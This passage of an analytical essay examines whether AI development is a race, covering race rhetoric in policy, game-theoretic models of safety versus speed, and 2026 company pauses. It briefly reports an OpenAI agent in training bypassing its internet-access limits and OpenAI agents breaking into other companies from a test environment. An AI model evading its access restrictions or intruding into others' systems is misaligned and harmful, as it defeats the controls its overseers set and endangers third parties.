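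However, the students in the experiments heard the game's name for an hour or two, while people in the AI industry have heard their competition called a race for years. Ministers, investors and students choosing a career hear it called that too. The experiments didn't test how the word affects any of these groups, so evidence of those effects has to come from elsewhere.

### Race rhetoric in AI policy

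In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the risks of talking about a race from those of an actual race. The dangers they consider include cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They note that the rhetoric partly reflects real changes, such as research groups competing for a small pool of talented people.

Most of the later argument concerns the United States and China. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 article in The Wire China, contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. It describes US companies using the supposed race with China to ask for energy infrastructure, an end to state regulation and access to copyrighted data.

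Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, gives examples. In 2017, according to The New Yorker, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later decided the warning was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". China's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI.

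In these cases, companies used the race as an argument, but it is harder to tell how often the argument changed a decision. Officials have also used the race to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in order to stay ahead, while David Sacks, as Donald Trump's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips.

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes how believing in a race could create one. When one country invests more because it thinks it is in a race, the other sees a threat and invests more too. Each then has better evidence that it was right to worry. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, and it could also happen between companies if each takes its rival's new data centre as proof that the rival will never slow down. Arbel and Tokson also think that the race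 may give laboratories that neglect safety "a convenient alibi". In that case, calling it a race would change those laboratories' excuses more than their behaviour, unless regulators accepted the excuse.

### Racing and having a reason to race

Critics of race talk make two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that there is no race, which is about what companies and countries are doing. The other is that racing is not in the racers' interest, which is about their payoffs. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, American companies are racing to build AGI but China is not.

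Arbel and Tokson write that the contest with China "isn't a race and isn't worth running." Their main evidence is that a lead doesn't last. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. They also point out that AI has no finish line. This makes winning less valuable, but companies can still hurry to stay ahead.

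Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, grants that people are racing but distinguishes this from the claim that their situation is a race. She compares them to chess champions who play fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. The champions are playing chess, but the event isn't a chess tournament, and they are making a mistake. Similarly, rival cities might hurry to be the first to drag wooden horses through their own gates, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

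The distinction matters to Grace because people cite the race to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss coordination as hopeless. Both arguments hold only if racing is in the racers' interest, and the fact that people are racing doesn't show that it is.

Her 2022 essay shows how players could look like they were behaving the same way under different payoffs. Two players each choose whether to build. Building lowers a player's own payoff by 1, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. She then adds a chance that any building destroys everything, which lowers both players' payoffs by 10.

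| Chance that building destroys everything | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Grace's "arms race") | 9 | 0 | −1 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50% ("safety-or-suicide race") | −1 | 0 | −6 | −10 | Stag hunt |
| Certain ("suicide race") | −11 | 0 | −11 | −10 | Harmony |

An outsider who sees both players building could be watching the first game, the second with two distrustful players, or even the third with two players who misunderstand it. Grace thinks the idea of a race is "stickier" than the alternatives, so people keep assuming the first game even when the danger has changed the payoffs. If so, calling it a race does harm by leading people to misjudge their payoffs, and better information would help. In the first game, the players already understand their payoffs, so telling them to stop calling it a race would achieve nothing.

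Grace's 2023 essay in TIME offers another picture, in which a crowd stands on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully. One person realizes that sprinting might break the ice, but he thinks that Bob might sprint anyway and that he can sprint more carefully than Bob. Grace argues that each person's best move could be to go slowly. Her runner might still disagree, because a player who trusts his own caution more than his rival's needs a good deal of assurance before he will hold back.

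She also argues that talk of an arms race encourages researchers and investors to pursue their own interests. It may matter a lot to them whether Meta beats Microsoft, and very little to most other people.

### Competition without the word

Defenders of the race model can reply that AI companies would still compete for customers, staff and capital, and could still lose their best researchers to rivals, even if nobody called it a race. A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) describes two "barely controlled AI races", one between the superpowers and one between about five companies.

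Some of the evidence against a winner-take-all race supports this reply. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that the most popular model on Cursor, a programming tool, changed nearly every month in 2025. This suggests that no company can win for good, but also that customers leave quickly, so a company that stopped improving its models for six months might lose many customers. Such competition could make P better than S even if the prize for finishing first were small.

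Naming the competitive pressure can also help people escape it. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement said this pressure would keep any company from slowing down alone, so they asked for government help. If they had described AI development as a set of independent research projects, they would have had no reason to ask for coordination.

Calling the competition a "prisoner's dilemma" can affect behaviour too. A company that hears its rivals' position described this way may conclude that they will race whatever it does. If the companies are actually in a stag hunt, that belief could be enough to make them race. The label could also lead negotiators to seek penalties and binding contracts when reliable information about the companies' plans might have been enough.

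### Separating the name from the competition

Race talk and competition tend to increase together. When a rival releases a better model, a company has more reason to hurry, and journalists have more reason to write about a race. To separate the effects of the two on behaviour, researchers would have to find or create cases in which only one of them changed.

A role-playing game like Intelligence Rising would be a good first test, especially with players from AI companies. The organisers could describe the same game to some groups as an "AI race", to others as a "shared AI safety problem" and to the rest without any name. Before each move, they could privately ask every team how likely its rivals were to hold back. If the name changed both the answers and the moves, it would probably be affecting behaviour by changing what teams expected of their rivals. If the name still affected teams' moves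 after they had seen what their rivals had done, it would have changed what they wanted. Comparing the named groups with the unnamed ones would show whether calling the game a race speeds people up or calling it a shared problem slows them down.

Evidence about real companies is harder to interpret. The White House changed its official wording in July 2025, when it published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race", but the plan also called for fewer rules on AI, so either change could explain any later speeding up by companies. Companies' internal records might be more useful. If a company shortened its safety tests soon after a rival's release and its managers discussed lost customers, competition would be the simpler explanation. The idea of a race would look more important if the company shortened the tests when no rival was close and its managers talked mainly about winning.

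## Why restraint is a matter of degree

The two-by-two table allows each company only two policies, restraining and racing. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work for safety reasons and continued the rest, so it is hard to say which policy either company followed.

### What the companies held back in 2026

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered only reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) that prepared its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

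After an OpenAI agent in training got around the limits on its internet access in September, the company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It promised to resume training only once it was confident in its new safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October.

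Anthropic loosened its rules on pausing development before it slowed some of its own work. In February it dropped a promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in August, the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, stopped using its riskier training environments.

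On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress across the industry. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He committed Anthropic only to the first step, which gives evaluators the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies have since let evaluators in without giving them everything promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

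Anthropic went further on 30 November, when it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and said it would wait longer if its security and safety work was not ready. It also decided to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Anthropic was therefore prepared to show some restraint alone, but much less than it would accept if its rivals had to do the same.

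These measures range from a two-week wait to a pause with no end date. They also slow different things. A company that delays a training run gets its next model later, but one that withholds a finished model can continue its research. Elon Musk drew this distinction in September, when he said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Evaluators may not slow anything, but they can check whether a company keeps its other promises.

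The conditions differ too, even within one company. Anthropic's February policy depends on how far ahead the company is. In June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, it offered to slow down only if every rival did. The November delay does not depend on rivals and ends when Anthropic is satisfied. Tech Trenches is sceptical of that delay because nobody outside the company can check the original date and Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, three weeks before announcing the delay.

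An analyst filling in the table has to decide how much slowing counts as restraint. If any slowdown for safety counts, both companies were restraining that autumn and the outcome was R, but if only a complete halt to development counts, both were racing and the outcome was P. Amodei's own standard doesn't help classify them. He wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting technical progress, and in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable". Pacing means advancing no faster than safety work does, so a company could stop pacing without speeding up if its safety research stalled.

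### A race with a dial for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which teams choose how careful to be. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

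A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, losing to a careful rival is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is small, even a weak team can win by being reckless.

Suppose two teams are fully hostile, μ is 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both have chosen a safety level of 0.8 and one lowers its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains about 0.008. But its AI is also slightly more likely to fail, and because the team already had an even chance of winning, it loses 0.005. The gain is larger, so the team lowers its safety level. At 0.3, the same reduction would gain it 0.003 and lose it 0.005, so it would raise its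 safety level instead. The gain and the loss are equal at a safety level of 0.5.

The general formula is s = μ/(en), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams. Five fully hostile teams choose a safety level of 0.2. Each has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it expects to bear less of the danger it creates by cutting corners. Two teams with half that enmity choose complete safety.

More surprisingly, teams that know more about each other's abilities, or even just their own, take more risks. The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams when μ is 1.

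| What each team knows | Full enmity (e = 1) | Half enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1/2 | 0 |
| Only its own | 2/3 | 0.56 |
| Everyone's | 2/3 | 0.42 |

If every team's capability is public and enmity is at its maximum, the more capable team only has to move fast enough to stay ahead, so its safety level equals its lead. Two capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1 differ by 1/3 on average, so the winner's average safety is 1/3 and the chance of disaster is 2/3. If teams know only their own capability, weak teams take large risks in case their rival is weak too.

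*Information Hazards in AI Races* discusses other models in which information makes a race safer. A team that overestimates its rival may take too many risks, and a team that learns it is far behind may give up. Armstrong and colleagues' result is therefore a warning that openness can backfire, but it doesn't mean companies should keep everything secret.

A two-action table can show part of this, since a fall in enmity can change the payoffs so that both teams switch from racing to restraint. But it can't show two teams settling on half the possible precautions unless the analyst has already made that one of the actions. With only two players, it also can't show that five teams would choose less safety than two teams would. The ordinary table also leaves out the information results, because its players know the payoffs and have no private knowledge of their own abilities.

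### Three games from one race

The way an analyst reduces the scale to two actions can also determine which game the table shows. The calculations below use the same model with two fully hostile teams, μ = 1, and neither team knowing its own or the other's capability. They follow from the model's rules but are not in the 2013 paper.

If a team chooses a safety level of 0.8 against a completely safe rival, it wins 68% of the time, and its AI is safe in 80% of those cases. Its payoff is 0.68 × 0.8, or about 0.54. Matching its rival would give it a 50% chance of winning, with a completely safe AI, for a payoff of 0.50. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

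| Safety level called "restrain" | Safety level called "race" | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.32 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | Stag hunt |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.12 | Harmony |

The teams and the technology are the same in every row. Three analysts could agree on every fact about this race and still disagree about whether it was a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or harmony, because they used different cutoffs for what counts as restraint.

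The stag hunt is the most misleading row. Either team would gain by dropping from complete safety to 0.8, but the table includes only a drop to 0.5, from which neither would gain, so complete safety looks like a stable agreement. If the teams took turns choosing their best reply, starting from complete safety, the first would choose 0.82, the second 0.70 and the first 0.62, and they would continue down towards 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues describe this kind of gradual slide as a ratchet.

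Leaving out small steps can also make a table too pessimistic. With half the enmity, two teams that both choose a safety level of 0.8 get a payoff of 0.600 each. If one team jumps to complete safety, it gets only 0.592, so in a table with only those two levels, both teams would stay at 0.8. But a team that moves up to 0.9 gets 0.6025, and this tiny gain starts a series of increases that ends with both teams at complete safety.

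### A race with a choice of speed

The 2013 model doesn't represent time, so a team can be more careful but can't decide to take another year. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, presents a model in which companies choose their speed. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

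Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and customers get the rest. Safety knowledge builds up month by month and lowers the hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred yet. A slower company therefore reaches each level of capability knowing more about how to control AI at that level, but it also stays there longer.

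The companies hurry for two reasons. First, a company that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. A company one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with 33% when all three are level. Second, a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three, but a company that speeds up considers only its own third of that loss and ignores the danger it imposes on its rivals.

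Gan measures the pressure by how much a month's delay must reduce the danger (the hazard added up over the whole period) before the companies accept it. If a common rule sets one speed for all, they accept the delay when it reduces the danger by at least 0.25% a month, which is the cost of waiting for their money. A company deciding alone counts only a third of the danger, so it requires three times as much, 0.75%. The contest adds 7.5 percentage points, the product of how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning (0.075), the number of rivals (2) and the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5). The company therefore requires a total reduction of about 8.3% a month.

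| | Reduction required per month of delay | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize does not depend on speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Gan chose these inputs to illustrate a scenario and did not estimate them. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing companies would spend half of their computing power on research, and made the contest just strong enough to produce that result. The table therefore shows what would have to be true for companies to race this hard, but it isn't evidence that they do. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, a common rule would lower it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead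 of 69.

The relative importance of the two forces is also less certain than the table suggests. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule, but removing it when the companies already count all the danger that their own research creates closes only 39% of that same gap.

A two-by-two table would count any common rule that all three companies obeyed as mutual restraint and give it the same payoff, R, even though the amount of restraint greatly affects the risk. A rule that could delay the end of takeoff by no more than 12 months would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe, compared with 5.8% under the unlimited rule.

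The amount of restraint is hard to measure because a large cut in research may delay progress only slightly. A company that cut its research from 50% of its computing power to 25% would lengthen takeoff by only about four months, to 22 months. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, so even a company that slows down will soon have much more of it to work with.

Restraint of one kind can also encourage racing of another. If every company had to use 25% of its computing power for safety, the racing companies would feel safe enough to raise their research share from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 53.6%, whereas the same safety requirement combined with a common rule on speed would reduce it to 4.1%. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. In Gan's model, the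 accord does not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each company still gains as much from speeding up.

### More companies, less safety

A two-player table also fixes the number of companies at two, and that number affects how much restraint each company chooses. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

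They also find a critical number of firms above which firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good, since staying out would not protect them from a rival's catastrophe. With fewer firms, each expects to benefit from reaching AGI. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but below the critical number it may also make AGI safer, because firms spend part of the extra money on safety. UChicago News quotes Dziuda as saying that the best policy may be to limit the number of competitors and then support them.

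Gan reaches a similar result with a different method. In Gan's model, two racing companies spend 11% of their computing power on research, three spend 50%, and four or five spend 95%, the maximum allowed. But Gan assumes here that the total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of companies. If each new company adds its own danger, companies may slow down in response to extra rivals, although the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated. Agreement between the two papers is therefore better evidence that extra companies increase the total danger than that they make each company faster.

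### When a rival slows down

A company that slows down alone hopes its rivals will follow and fears they will speed up to take its place. In a stag hunt, a company makes the same choice as its rival. In chicken, it makes the opposite choice, and in a prisoner's dilemma, it races whatever its rival does.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well. Gan finds that whether they do depends on the prize. When one company slows, each of its rivals has a better chance of winning, and so more to lose from a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down too. But a rival whose chance of winning has risen from a third towards a half also gains more from each extra month's lead, which is a reason to speed up.

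For a small slowdown, the fear of loss is stronger if the prize is large compared with what a company is worth without it. With n equally strong companies, the prize has to be more than n(n − 2) times that value, which is 15 times for five companies and 3 times for three. For two companies the threshold is zero, so any prize is enough. An analyst who simplified Gan's industry to two players would therefore conclude that rivals always follow a small slowdown, when in a larger industry they might do the opposite.

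The size of the slowdown also matters. In Gan's main example, the prize is exactly three times the value of a company without it, so two rivals would not respond to a very small slowdown by the third company. If that company cut its research share from 50% to 0.06%, each rival's chance of the prize would rise from a third to almost a half, and both would cut their own share from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, which is only 27% of the reduction the companies would achieve if all three cut their share to 0.06%.

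A smaller sacrifice achieves less. If the company cut its research share only to 10%, its rivals would cut theirs to 46% and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 68%. A two-action table that counted any share above 20% as racing would not show the rivals' response, because they would be racing before and after the cut in both cases.

Experiments and recent events give weak support to the idea that companies follow each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players tended to match their rival's choice from the previous round, while their own previous choice made little difference. Altman's promise to admit evaluators came soon after Amodei's. Amodei believes that recruitment helps spread such practices, and he asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. But admitting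 evaluators slows a company much less than delaying a model does, so rivals might copy the first and not the second.

Companies can also wait for the opposite reason, which is that a rival is moving fast. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) consider firms that choose when to put AI on the market. Some rush because being first is valuable, but others hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments without taking the risk themselves. If the rival stopped, a company waiting to learn from it would no longer have that reason to wait.

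### Choices that really are binary

Defenders of two-action models can point out that many important choices have only two options. A company either signs an agreement or doesn't, and at any given moment it has either started a training run or not. When OpenAI's managers decided whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, they had to choose yes or no, however long they might have debated its dangers.

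Models with only two actions can also produce rich results. In his 1973 article "Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving", the economist Thomas Schelling studied groups in which each person chooses between two options, and each person's payoff depends on how many others choose the same way. His first example was ice hockey, where many players would have liked a rule requiring helmets but did not wear them while the other players went without.

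Schelling asked how many people would have to cooperate before the cooperators were better off than if nobody cooperated. Suppose five AI companies are considering an agreement to slow down. Each signature raises every company's payoff by 1, but signing lowers the signer's own payoff by 2.5. A company that signed alone would lose 1.5, so none would. Two signatories would each lose 0.5, but three would each gain 0.5, even if the other two companies stayed out and gained 3 each. At least three companies must therefore sign for the signatories to be better off than with no agreement, though each would still be tempted to leave.

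Schelling's results show that binary choices are not always too simple, but they depend on having many players. If a hundred people each choose whether to cooperate, the share who do can be any whole percentage from 0% to 100%, so the group's cooperation is still a matter of degree. With two companies, the share can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A two-by-two table therefore cannot show degrees of restraint by each company or across a larger group, such as whether restraint by three companies out of five is enough.

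A choice that looks binary may also be a matter of degree. Anthropic either starts a training run on a given day or doesn't, but in November it postponed one by at least six weeks and left open a longer delay. A company can also release a model to a few selected customers before offering it to everyone. An analyst who records only a final yes or no may miss the company's actual decision about how long to wait or how widely to release.

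### When two actions are enough

Reducing a scale of restraint to two options leaves out nothing companies would do on their own if they would choose one of the extremes anyway. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take almost no precautions if capability hardly matters, and all of them if it matters enough. In Gan's model, four or five racing companies spend as much as they can on research. But a table with only the extremes could still leave out a useful compromise for an agreement between such companies.

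Two actions are also enough when the consequences change abruptly at a threshold. If a company's payoff depends only on whether it meets a legal deadline, an analyst can treat missing it by a day and missing it by a month as the same action. Few dangers of AI seem to have such a threshold, but an agreement can create one, for example by fining any company that starts a training run before an agreed date.

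A table with two actions can prove that a particular agreement would break down, but not that it would hold. If a company gains by moving from the agreed level of safety to 0.8, the agreement is unstable, whatever other levels are available. But if the company doesn't gain by moving to 0.5, it might still gain by moving to 0.8, as the hostile teams did. Anyone who uses a two-by-two table to argue that a slowdown would hold should therefore include the small violation that a company would find most tempting, such as starting a training run a few weeks early.

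## Leads, hidden progress and repeated moves

In the two-by-two table, both companies choose once, without seeing the other's choice. Real AI companies choose again every month and can respond to each other, as Sam Altman did when he matched Dario Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators. They also rarely start level. A company six months ahead can slow down for three months and still lead, while a company that is behind would fall further back by slowing down. Because companies use new models internally before releasing them, a rival may not learn that a company has sped up until months later.

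### Repeated moves

Suppose two companies play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 every month, and after each month there is a 90% chance that the competition continues. Both follow a plan called a grim trigger, in which each restrains until the other races, then races for good. If neither breaks the plan, each expects ten months at 3, or 30 in all. A company that races in the first month gets 5, followed by an expected nine months at 1, or 14 in all. Racing is still dominant within any single month, but over the whole competition restraint yields more than twice as much. With these payoffs, neither company gains by breaking the plan as long as the chance of another month is at least one half.

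The threat of punishment works only if the companies don't know which month will be the last. If both knew it was December, they would race in December, because there would be no later month in which to punish them. Since they would race in December whatever happened in November, they would have no reason to hold back in November either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

A prize that ends the competition weakens the threat of punishment, even when nobody knows the end date, because a rival can't punish a company that has already won. Suppose a company that races alone has a 20% chance of winning a prize of 100, and that nobody can win it once both are racing. A company that races in the first month expects 5 from that month, 20 from the chance of the prize, and 7.2 from the months that follow, when its rival punishes it if it hasn't won. The total is 32.2, more than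 the 30 from restraint.

### When companies can change speed

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment, and it sees its rival's progress immediately. A company's capability is the sum of its past speeds.

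A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that deal with AI, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below this threshold. Once that company is above it, both companies face the same hazard, which may grow as the company gets further above the threshold. A catastrophe permanently ends both companies' profits.

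Until then, a company's profit rises at a rate α for each unit of its own capability and falls at a rate β for each unit of its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both companies earn more when they advance together. Pacing here means advancing at speed g, in step with safety.

The danger can change during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety threshold as valuable as it is under the changing hazard. Two cutoffs then divide the possible cases. The example in the table uses g = 1/2, α = 2 and β = 1.

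| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

The cutoffs come from comparing the hazard with the extra profit growth from racing. A company that races instead of pacing gains capability faster by 0.5. This adds 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 to the growth rate of its own profit and subtracts 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 from its rival's. If both companies race, each one's growth rate therefore rises by 0.5, so both prefer racing together to pacing together when the hazard is below 0.5. But a company whose rival will race anyway loses 0.5 whether it races or paces, so it compares the hazard with the full 1.0 from its own progress.

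These results describe equilibria in which a company's speed depends only on the current positions of the two companies and of safety. In the pacing equilibrium, a company that is behind always races to catch up. A leader at the safety threshold may pace until its rival draws level, after which both pace. If the two are level and slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, waiting is not worthwhile and they race forever, even in the most dangerous range.

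### What a leader risks by slowing down

Between the cutoffs, a leader has to guess which equilibrium its rival expects. Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9, the leader is at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and its rival has a capability of 0.10. The payoffs below are per unit of the leader's current profit. Fudenberg and Koh give the payoffs for racing at once and for slowing against a rival that keeps racing. The payoff for slowing against a rival that also slows follows from their formulas.

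| The leader | The rival, once it has caught up | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Races at once | Never catches up | 0.3448 |
| Slows to speed g | Keeps racing, and the leader races again | 0.3396 |
| Slows to speed g | Slows too | 0.3699 |

If the rival is committed to racing, a leader that slows down gives up its lead for only a short period of safety. The leader should therefore race, and racing remains an equilibrium. But slowing down against such a rival lowers the leader's payoff by only 1.5%, while slowing down together raises it by 7%. The leader should try slowing down if it thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that the rival will join in. This threshold is so low because the leader can race again as soon as its rival refuses to slow down. A model with a single, final choice between restraint and racing omits that option.

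Companies can also use a grim trigger in this model, pacing until one of them races and then both racing from then on. Fudenberg and Koh show that this strategy sustains pacing if the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff and both companies do at least as well pacing together as racing together. The threat to race is credible because racing is a best reply to a rival that races.

However, cooperation between the companies isn't always safe for everyone else. If the companies are patient enough and the hazard is constant above the threshold, in some cases both earn more by taking turns racing past safety than they would by pacing. An outsider who saw each company let the other go first might mistake this for restraint.

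### Progress that rivals see late

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a company's new capability reaches the public only after a fixed time, the deployment lag. Until then, rivals can't see it, and it brings neither profit nor danger. A company that secretly races can therefore build a lead before its rival reacts. When the rival finds out, the lead equals the lag multiplied by 1 − g, and the company keeps it because both then race at the same speed.

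If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails no matter how short the lag is. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, because the danger alone deters a company from racing. Between the cutoffs, whether pacing can survive depends on how long the lag is.

In the same example, with a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing fails once the lag is longer than about 0.61 units of time. One unit is a long time in this model, enough for a company that races while its rival stands still to multiply its profit by more than seven. At a hazard of 0.6, the threshold falls to only 0.09 units, because a company that fears the race less has less reason to give up a secret lead.

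This gives outside evaluators a use beyond checking that a company's models are safe. An evaluator who can see unreleased models could tell rivals that a company had sped up, in time for them to match it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to such disclosure. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once, so they cannot use what they learn to punish anyone. Disclosure still doesn't guarantee pacing, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

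The assumption that hidden models bring no danger is doubtful, because the OpenAI agents that broke into other companies in July 2026 did so from a test environment. If internal models are dangerous too, a company that secretly races faces the risk of catastrophe sooner, which makes cheating less attractive than the formula implies. But it also exposes its rival to that risk before the rival knows that anything has changed.

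The model also has only two companies, and it assumes that their choices don't affect the speed of safety progress. Real companies do much of the safety research themselves. A company that slowed its capability work might move researchers to safety and raise g, or its safety research might stall without more advanced models to study. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.1 and 0.2, so the companies' effect on g could determine which range they are in.

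Companies in the model care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier if companies also counted the harm to everyone else. But the model also has no final prize. A company can never end the competition, however far ahead it gets, so its rival can always retaliate.

### Copying a rival when there is a prize

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with a prize at the end. In the model, 100 simulated players race each other in pairs, and each player tends to copy others who have earned more. This drops the assumption that players work out their best replies. Two experiments published in 2026 derive from this model.

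In every round, each player develops AI safely or unsafely. Safe development costs 1. Unsafe development is free and, in the main example, 1.5 times as fast. The two players share an income of 4 a round in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first wins 10,000. But a player who has been unsafe may lose everything, and the probability of this rises with the share of rounds in which they were unsafe.

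Each player follows one of three plans: always play safe, always play unsafe, or play safe in the first round and then copy its rival's last move. Copying works like a milder grim trigger, since the player punishes its rival only for as long as the rival stays unsafe.

In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round, so the players care mostly about their regular income. An unsafe player can take advantage of a copier only once, and safe players and copiers take over the population unless the risk is low. In a race of 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round. A copier that meets an unsafe rival falls behind in the first round, then matches its rival's speed and never catches up. Players that are always unsafe spread unless the risk is very high, and adding copiers does not change the conditions under which this happens.

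In these short races, Han and colleagues find that safety is better for the players as a whole when an always-unsafe player has more than a 33% chance of losing everything. At 33%, the risk offsets the benefit of finishing in two-thirds of the time. But safe behaviour spreads only when the risk is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the players end up unsafe even though they would all be better off if everyone were safe. This range widens when more than two teams race, because there is a greater chance that at least one of them is unsafe and wins.

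### An experiment with people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, from July 2026, tested a similar game with human players. The researchers recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and used 338 in their main analysis. Participants played in pairs, each playing a company in a "technological race".

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw what the other had done. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Each player got 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last, for an average of nine. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level.

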